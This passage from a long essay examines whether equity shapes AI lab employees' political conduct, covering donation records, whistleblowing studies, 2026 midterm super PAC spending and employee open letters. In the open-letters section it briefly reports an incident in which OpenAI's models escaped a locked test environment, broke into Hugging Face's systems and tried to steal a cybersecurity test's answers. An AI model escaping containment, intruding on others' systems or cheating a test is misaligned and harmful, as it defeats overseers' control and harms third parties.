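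Employees whose donations didn't match the chief executive's preferences were also more likely to leave. Fedaseyeu, Babenko and Zhang write in a summary that they couldn't distinguish employees who quit from those the company fired. In either case, a workforce can come to agree with its chief executive without anyone changing their mind. This is a serious problem for any study of Anthropic or OpenAI, where some people chose their employer because of its position on safety.

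Donation records leave out most employees, because most people never give a candidate more than $200. Surveys cover more of them. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez commissioned a telephone survey of more than 1,000 US employees. A quarter said a boss or supervisor had tried to involve them in politics, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*. Much of this was harmless, such as information about how to register to vote. But about 7% described messages that made them uncomfortable or that threatened layoffs, plant closures or shorter hours. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 10%.

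*American Employers as Political Machines* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2017) found that employees who received political requests from their employer were much more likely to report taking part in politics around the 2014 election. The requests worked about as well as those from unions and political parties, and best when accompanied by warnings of job losses. Participation was self-reported, and employers may target employees already interested in politics.

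The threat of losing a job should be weaker at a frontier lab because its researchers can easily find another job, but they could still lose their unvested equity.

Large shareholders can also influence a company's political giving. Many US companies run a political action committee, which collects voluntary donations from employees and passes them to candidates. *Investing in influence*, by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, found that after an institutional investor acquired a large stake in a company, the committee's donations became more similar to the investor's own. The same happened when the investor bought the shares because the company had joined a stock index, so the similarity is less likely to be explained by investors choosing companies with similar politics.

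The pattern was stronger when managers faced contentious proposals at shareholder meetings and so perhaps needed the investor's support. Anthropic's employees probably have less of this influence, because their ordinary shares give them little say in such votes.

### Owning the employer's stock

Accounting fraud is a better test of how owning the employer's stock affects what employees do, because one employee who reports a fraud can bring down the share price, while one donor rarely decides an election. In that respect, reporting a fraud is more like delaying a product over its safety tests than like making a donation.

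In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied a 1996–2011 sample of 663 companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances. According to Fortune (2017), the companies granted employees 14% more stock options during the alleged misreporting and 32% fewer after it ended.

Among companies that misreported, those that granted more stock options to ordinary staff were less likely to face a whistleblower. Options granted to these staff during the misreporting averaged 1.37% of the company's shares where an employee made allegations and 2.44% where nobody did. Call and colleagues concluded that options discourage employees from reporting fraud, and that the pattern of grants fits managers' incentive to keep employees quiet.

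In a published response, Sloan (2016) called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. A company that overstates its profits will often have an inflated share price, which makes options look like generous pay, so it might grant more of them even if its managers never thought about whistleblowers. A company may also have had fewer allegations because fewer people could see its fraud.

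Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found a related pattern in behaviour that is often legal. When companies gave ordinary employees more stock options, they also did more to manage their reported earnings, by changing real business activities, such as postponing spending, rather than by changing accounting estimates. They found that neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link.

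This may be more relevant to AI safety than outright fraud. An employee who would never hide a dangerous test result might agree to postpone an expensive round of tests until after a product launch. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that monitors pay more attention to financial reporting when ordinary employees receive large grants. But those monitors look at a company's accounts, and few outsiders can check its safety tests as closely.

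### Who exposes fraud, and do rewards help?

Shareholders rarely expose corporate fraud, which suggests that owning stock does not make people watch a company carefully. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed each one. Excluding cases that came out through the company's own management, shareholders exposed 3% and employees exposed 17%, more than any other group.

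Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence through their work, but most still had good reasons to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care didn't have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards don't seem to have produced many false claims. The three successful claims that had been settled paid an average of $46.7 million.

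These comparisons include only frauds that somebody exposed, and only 27 cases in which an employee did so. Health care may also differ from other industries in ways that the economists couldn't measure. But a laboratory experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) supports their conclusion. Financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report lawbreaking, and did little to displace their concern about what other people would think.

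Small rewards for reporting wrongdoing may be worse than none. In an experiment described by NC State (2015), people who had been offered money for reporting a fraud became more willing to report it when the amount went up, but people who hadn't been offered money at first did not. The researchers attributed this to the first offer turning reporting into an economic decision. Equity might have a similar effect on a lab employee, who already knows roughly how much a fall in the share price would cost her.

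Dyck and colleagues also tested whether stock options had encouraged employees to speak up. They counted employees as having a shareholder's incentive if their company's average option holding was in the top quarter, above $6,699. This made no difference to the results. That is mild evidence against the idea that equity makes employees more likely to report wrongdoing, but the holdings were tiny compared with those at a frontier lab.

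### Large, concentrated and hard to sell

Anthropic's employees, excluding the founders, hold an average of perhaps $17.5 million each, about 2,600 times the $6,699 threshold. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share price fell by about 20% in the two days around the fraud's exposure. A 20% fall would cost the average Anthropic employee $3.5 million, while somebody with $6,699 in shares would lose about $1,300, which is unlikely to decide whether they report a crime.

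But keeping quiet saves her that money only if the problem stays hidden until she sells. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody else will expose it before then. Her report then costs her an expected $1.05 million rather than $3.5 million. If delay would make the eventual fall in her stock's value much worse, she might even be better off reporting the problem now.

A lockup makes silence less valuable to an employee, because she can't sell her stock before the wrongdoing becomes public. Consistent with this, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found in an experiment that people with stock they could sell freely were less willing to report wrongdoing than people with restricted stock. They suggested that people who could sell freely could avoid the loss by selling before anyone blew the whistle.

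In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people who had received stock options, mostly managers and executives, to imagine discovering that a senior colleague was inflating profits. Participants rated how likely they were to report it to an anonymous hotline, from 1 to 7. Those with valuable options that began to vest the next day gave an average answer of 6.04. For equally valuable options that began to vest in four years, the reported averages imply about 5.4.

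That second group seems more like recently hired lab employees, whose equity is valuable but who can't yet access most of it. But the difference is about half a point on a scale of what people said they would do, and they may act differently when their own money is involved. Overall, people with options were no less willing to report than a comparison group without them, although more than half of that group had held options at some point.

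The first group's willingness may not be entirely admirable either. Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud. 85% said they realised that this was insider trading. An employee whose lockup ends in two weeks is similarly tempted to wait until then before raising a problem.

It also matters whether a person's wealth is concentrated in one company. The Israeli and Finnish studies are about people becoming investors, and an investor with a broad portfolio has reason to care about the whole economy. An employee with most of her wealth in one lab has more reason to care about that lab's product launches, competitors and regulators. The evidence on employee stock options is closer to her situation than the evidence on voting, though it is less rigorous.

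This evidence is about fraud, which tends to come out because the company eventually runs short of the money it claimed to have. A model with a dangerous flaw, by contrast, may earn good money for years before anything goes wrong, so an employee who stays quiet about it has a better chance of selling her shares in time.

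## Where does lab employees' political money go?

In the 2026 US elections, lab employees who gave large sums mostly supported candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. This was true at both OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the main group on the other side. But these donors are a small minority of lab staff, and some kinds of political giving leave no public record.

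### How an employee can give

An Anthropic engineer who wants to help a candidate for Congress can give the campaign up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. This is called hard money, and the campaign decides how to spend it. She can also give any amount to a super PAC, which may advertise for the same candidate but may not coordinate with the campaign.

| Recipient | Federal limit per person | Public record of the donor |
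|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | Yes, once gifts pass $200 |
| A company's political action committee | $5,000 a year | Yes, once gifts pass $200 |
| A super PAC | None | Yes, once gifts pass $200 |
| A 501(c)(4) non-profit | None | Usually none |

The law doesn't limit how many candidates one person can support, so a rich donor can give the maximum to dozens. But it bars foreign citizens from giving unless they are permanent residents, which excludes some lab staff.

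Candidates generally prefer hard money. In Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, says a campaign can spend it on staff and on its own message. A super PAC may run a clumsy advertisement that the candidate cannot stop. In *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, Shultz (2026) says the ban on coordination between campaigns and super PACs is weak in practice. The Federal Election Commission, which is supposed to enforce the ban, had four of its six seats vacant in October.

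Employees whose wealth is mostly equity have a tax reason to give to a 501(c)(4). To support a campaign, they would normally sell shares first and pay tax on any gain. They avoid that tax if they give the shares directly to a 501(c)(4), as Transformer notes in a correction to its article. The group doesn't have to name its donors, so these donations of shares are also the hardest to trace.

### Gifts to candidates

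Transformer counted the donations that federal filings attributed to lab employees up to the end of March 2026. Anthropic staff made 302, worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI staff made 162, worth more than $300,000. The Anthropic donors gave an average of just over $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors.

The three biggest Anthropic donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together almost a third of the Anthropic total. The median donor gave $6,500 directly to campaigns, and the median gift was $3,500, the most one person can give a candidate for one election.

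The two largest recipients of Anthropic staff's political donations were candidates for the House of Representatives, and together they received a third of the money. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and the main author of the RAISE Act, received $186,000. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, received more than $110,000.

Some of these donors probably took advice from outside their companies. Transformer links the pattern to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort where they will do the most good, and found public threads urging readers to support Bores and Wiener. Staff at AI safety organisations with no product to sell gave to the same two candidates. One of those organisations, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main donor.

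The filings contain errors. They listed one person as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations, about 6% of the OpenAI total, after that person had left for Anthropic in 2024. They also record donors' employers but not their shareholdings, so someone who joined Anthropic last month counts as an Anthropic donor but a former employee with $10 million in Anthropic stock doesn't.

In August, Pho and Waldron (2026) extended the count to the end of June in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

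| Recipient | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
| Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Bores | $790,000 from one person | $200,000 from one person |
| Public First, a super PAC for AI safeguards | $2.2 million from five people, excluding the chief executive | No gift reported |
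| Guardrails Alliance, a group for AI safeguards | No gift reported | $205,000 from two people |

Anthropic employees who donated to Bores's campaign gave an average of about $5,600, compared with $5,400 for OpenAI employees, and the averages for Wiener were similarly close. Anthropic employees gave these campaigns more in total because more of them donated. The averages are similar partly because the law caps what one person can give a candidate at $7,000.

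Google DeepMind staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races in the same period. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer, gave $250,000 of it to Public First. Four people gave Wiener about $19,000, and at least half of those donations came from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who has since resigned.

Federal filings don't cover donations to state campaigns. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while the state's lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026).

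### Super PACs and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

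Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors to Leading the Future. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that they originally promised it $50 million but cancelled the second half after protests from OpenAI staff. Mission Local put the couple's combined gifts to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, at $50 million, which implies about $25 million for each super PAC.

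Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has one super PAC for each party. The network is centred on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this. Some of the rest may have come from employees of Anthropic or other labs, but a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose that.

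Gifts to the Public First super PAC are public, but news outlets have reported different amounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million in May (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Mission Local reported that five employees gave another $2.2 million. But the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying a Bloomberg story in *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), reported that Amodei and five employees together gave "over $2.2 million", which would mean the employees gave only about $1.2 million.

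The higher figure looks right. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an audit on a site run by AI models, lists individual entries from the federal filings. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000, for a total of about $2.15 million, not counting Amodei. The audit found no gift from Adam Jermyn, the fifth employee on Mission Local's list, among the 40 largest entries for Anthropic staff. A small gift from Jermyn would fit both accounts.

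These four people gave more than twice the total that Transformer had counted from all Anthropic donors. Employees' influence through super PACs therefore depends on a few very rich people rather than on the workforce. Anthropic's 2025 tender offer could have paid for gifts of this size, but the filings don't show where donors got the money.

Two smaller groups received money from OpenAI staff. Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4) by October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores. Some Democrats object that it opposes Democratic candidates, which could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. Dream NYC began with a single $50,000 donation from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher whose gifts later reached $790,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe,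 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave it $200,000.

Anthropic also has a political action committee, AnthroPAC, which it announced in April and which is funded by employees rather than the company. When Transformer wrote about it, employees had given $119,019 and the committee hadn't yet chosen any candidates, though observers expected it to support both parties. Each person can give at most $5,000, so at least 24 people must have contributed. OpenAI has no such committee.

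Lab employees provided only a small part of the money on the pro-regulation side. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October, according to Curi, and the donors included people from outside the labs, such as the manager of a cryptocurrency fund. Anthropic staff's known donations total roughly $4 million, which would be about a twelfth of that sum even if all of them counted towards it.

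Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger total of more than $180 million, which covers donations from AI companies and their leading figures to political groups connected to the industry. The total includes money from both opponents and supporters of regulation.

### What Anthropic gave as a company

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stated that both were only for public education and policy work and couldn't be used to influence the election of any candidate. Early reports had described the first gift as election money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and Bloomberg's article was titled *Anthropic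 Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Even with the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million can indirectly increase election spending. If it pays for policy staff and public education, Public First Action can use more of its unrestricted money on elections. How much more depends on what the group would have spent on those without Anthropic's money. The restriction means Anthropic itself didn't pay for advertisements supporting Bores, but Amodei and the other individual donors to the super PAC may have.

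As shareholders, employees also paid for part of the corporate gifts. If staff own about 15% of Anthropic, their share of the $40 million was about $6 million, more than all their known personal donations. Unlike those donations, the $6 million came from every employee with equity, including those who disagree with Public First. Olson expected corporations to act for their stockholders in this way.

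### Tom Brown's Republican donations

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, in 2026. Shultz found three earlier federal donations by Brown, all to Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a candidate in Virginia in 2021, and the maximum of $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon candidate with wealthy supporters in effective altruism.

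According to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026), state records show that Brown also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. He apparently gave another $25,000 to a group that recruits Republican candidates for local office in Texas, though it is less certain that he was the donor because the record lists the donor's occupation as "engineer". Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, had begun making maximum donations to Republicans in April.

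Shultz sees this as a rebrand for the company's benefit. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February, the company sued in March, and Brown then became one of its main contacts with the White House. The timing fits this explanation. Brown, whose estimated net worth was $15.5 billion in October, also has more to gain from good relations with the government than any ordinary employee. But the couple's politics may also have changed, as a Wall Street Journal profile reported that they privately call themselves allies of the Republican party. The filings can't show which explanation is right.

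Brown's donation to Blackburn is especially hard to interpret. She welcomes data centres to Tennessee, which suits Anthropic's business. She also opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws, and Public First Action supported her for that reason. Several other Anthropic executives and employees gave to her campaign in a single week in late June, when she still faced a difficult primary. Brown gave in September, a month after Blackburn had won the primary.

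The same caution applies to Brockman and Amodei. Brockman's gifts supported lighter regulation, which could save OpenAI money, and Amodei's supported stricter rules that Anthropic might find easier to meet than its rivals would. Both may also have given out of conviction. In October, Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that OpenAI executives were publicly asking for federal safety rules while Leading the Future spent millions on candidates who opposed restrictions.

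### How the candidates fared

Bores finished second in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, losing to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Other estimates of the two networks' spending are slightly lower. Bloomberg's total for both sides was more than $29 million, perhaps because it included smaller groups such as Dream NYC.

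Neither side got everything it wanted. Leading the Future helped keep Bores, an author of an AI law, out of Congress, but the winner also supports AI safety measures. Public First, which backed Bores, lost despite spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Its money may even have hurt him, since his opponents accused him of owing favours to billionaires.

At least $126,500 of the hard money that Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave Bores's campaign couldn't have helped him in the Democratic primary, which he lost. The 61 donors gave $340,000, but with a limit of $3,500 each, they could give no more than $213,500 for the primary. The rest was for the general election. Federal rules require a candidate who loses the primary to return such money or get the donor's permission to use it for another election.

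*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks of AI groups spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores in the New York race. They then became much more cautious, and by 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than the AI groups spent on any other competitive general election race. In November she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost.

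It is hard to tell how much AI policy mattered, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whichever group supported her. Voter anger about data centres helped the Democrats in key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), but voters who dislike a data centre in their county don't necessarily care about safety tests for frontier models.

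Success rates are also a poor guide. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a group can inflate its rate by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, but its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

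AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner, as White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Most of their money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the result is weak evidence about AI donors. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

### Did employees follow their employers?

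Donors at Anthropic supported the same side as their chief executive, while OpenAI's biggest employee donors gave to groups that opposed the one Brockman was funding. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following" their employers. She said they have hard-to-replace skills, money to give and presumably secure jobs. Both companies said their employees donate as private individuals.

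But it isn't clear that OpenAI's employees were donating against their company. Brockman backs Leading the Future, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave much less, and to other recipients. Altman donated $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who had introduced an AI safety bill, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000. Babenko and colleagues found that employees tend to support their chief executive's candidates, and this small example fits that pattern. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

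Anthropic fits the same pattern more fully, but its staff may not have followed anyone's lead. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic. He gave $400,000 to a group that Amodei also supports, but beliefs they shared before he took the job explain this better than the chief executive's influence does. People with such beliefs are more likely to apply to Anthropic and more likely to be hired there. The largest donors at OpenAI also seem to work mostly on safety.

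The donors at both companies held equity, or at least worked for companies that grant it, and still gave to politicians who had written laws regulating their employers. This is evidence against the simplest theory, that employees donate to protect the share price from regulation. The evidence would be stronger if the laws were clearly expensive to comply with, but the RAISE Act and SB 53 add little expense for a lab that already publishes its safety framework and reports incidents. Investors might even prefer such laws if they expect harsher ones otherwise.

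Donations are also a weak test of self-interest, because one gift barely affects the value of the donor's shares. A researcher who gives Bores $7,000 might still hesitate to delay a product launch.

The employees who didn't donate could have quite different views. The 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores are less than 1% of a workforce of about 5,300. An engineer who thinks the RAISE Act is a mistake has little reason to spend money opposing it when Leading the Future already has tens of millions of dollars to do so. So the lack of large employee donations against regulation doesn't show that few employees oppose it.

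Google DeepMind staff have less to gain or lose from AI rules through their shares than staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those known to have donated mostly gave to the same side. The evidence is four donors to Wiener and one very large gift to Public First, which is too little to tell whether a smaller financial stake affects giving.

All of these donations came before Anthropic's listing. If the same people give more to supporters of strict rules after selling shares, that could simply be because they have more cash. Those who give shares to a 501(c)(4) instead won't appear in the federal filings.

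## What have employees asked for in open letters?

Few lab employees donate to politicians, but many more sign open letters. By the end of June 2026, 45 Anthropic employees had donated to Alex Bores's campaign. A month later, more than 500 signed an open letter asking the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. Signing is free and takes a minute, so letters avoid much of the problem Olson described, in which each member of a large group leaves the work to the others. Because signing is so easy, a signature is also weaker evidence than a donation of how much someone cares.

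### A Right to Warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company would not use contracts to stop people criticising it over risks, or punish them for doing so. It would let staff report concerns anonymously to its board, regulators and an independent organisation. It would support open criticism, and it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

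Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The Hill reported that six withheld their names. Only five were current employees, namely Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and four anonymous OpenAI staff.

Of the four letters discussed here, only this one mentions the signatories' own wealth. Under its first principle, a company could not retaliate against critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit", which at a lab mostly means equity. OpenAI had threatened departing employees with this kind of retaliation in its exit contracts, so signatories who held OpenAI shares would have gained from the change they asked for. The public would probably have gained too, since people speak more freely about an employer that can't take their shares away.

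OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 later protected some lab staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it didn't create a general right to publish confidential information.

### Support for SB 1047

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Governor Newsom in support of SB 1047. They argued that labs could reasonably test their most powerful models for severe harms and guard against the harms they found.

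OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had concluded, after it was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Current OpenAI employees who signed the letter were therefore publicly contradicting their employer, while Anthropic employees who signed were roughly agreeing with theirs. Newsom vetoed the bill less than three weeks after the letter.

Because the companies opposed the bill, this letter is fairly good evidence that some employees will support a rule their employer expects to be costly. It is weaker evidence about how equity affects employees' views, because the signatories included former employees who may have owned no shares, and the bill would have applied to every large developer, not just the signatories' companies.

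### We Will Not Be Divided

The next letter was about military contracts. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the US military's use of its models, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

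The signatories thought officials were pressuring each company by making it fear that its rival would accept the military's terms. They argued that this could work only while employees at each company were unsure what the others thought. A public list of names could weaken that strategy even if nobody in government read it, because it would show each company's staff and managers that people at the other company also wanted to refuse.

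The result was mixed at best. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the military. Altman said the agreement kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that those limits were as strong as Anthropic's.

This request would have cost the signatories' employers money more directly than the other three. Both companies would have lost the military as a customer, possibly to a competitor willing to accept its terms. But the contracts were small compared with the value of either company, so the value of an employee's shares would hardly have fallen.

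### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a locked test environment onto the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

It asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories gave three reasons. The leading labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI progress too fast for people to understand or control. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Nobody yet has the tools to slow all of them together.

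The employees wanted the option of a pause, with a neutral third party able to check that every lab was complying, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly all gave a current employer. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) described the letter on 2 August. By then Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a competitor, had also signed.

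Many signatories were executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; four of his co-founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was among the leading names on the first day.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter had 62 signatories at Meta. On the day it came out, however, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

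Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. So although employees signed as individuals, the letter was partly a joint statement by companies. By contrast, many people signed the SB 1047 letter against their employer's position.

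This probably made signing safer. No current OpenAI employee signed "A Right to Warn" by name in 2024, whereas two years later hundreds signed openly, including the company's head of safety. But nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names. Some may have been worried about future employers, online abuse or their immigration status rather than their managers.

### Who signed, and at what rate?

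Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated each company's signing rate on the evening of 28 July by dividing its number of signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced the figures.

| Company | Signatures | LinkedIn headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
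| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These rates are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, and the LinkedIn headcounts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The Google headcount also seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business. The true rate at Google DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%.

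The order of the signing rates fits the idea that equity makes people favour rules that bind every lab, but OpenAI's rate doesn't fit it well. Google DeepMind's staff have the least at stake in frontier AI, which is consistent with their place in the order. OpenAI employees' stock depends on frontier AI about as much as Anthropic employees' stock does, yet their signing rate was much closer to Google's.

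Hiring probably explains the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI better, since more of Anthropic's staff likely agreed with the letter before they joined. Amodei's signature may also have mattered, if employees follow their chief executive on letters as they often do on donations. The rates can't show how much each contributed.

Mowshowitz reported that the most senior people signed at much higher rates than other staff, and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. Senior people usually own the most stock, so a large holding didn't stop them from signing. It may not have encouraged them either, if the organisers asked them first.

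Some of the largest employee donors to super PACs also signed, including Daniel Ziegler, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic and Kate Woolverton of Google. Ziegler had also signed "A Right to Warn" as a former OpenAI employee.

More than 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed by the end of the first day. Some may have agreed but been on holiday, missed the request or preferred to keep out of public arguments.

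### Was the letter too soft?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. The statement opens with the hope that AI could create a much better future, although that outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers promising better commutes from a bridge that officials would close immediately, because some experts think it has a 2–20% chance of collapsing and others think the chance is 90%.

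Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected readers would think of the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories meant machines that could wipe out humanity. He proposed asking for an option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was more accurate but supported the softer one, because many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. He thought the vagueness was deliberate and that the letter said about as much as it could without losing important signatories. People could sign it whether they wanted a slowdown next month or thought one would probably never be necessary.

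The comments signatories left on the site support this. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

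Because the wording is soft, the number of signatures could greatly overstate support for slowing AI down. More than 1,200 people agreed only that governments should have a way to do so. If Congress proposed a specific limit on training runs, some of them would probably oppose it.

### Did the letter achieve anything?

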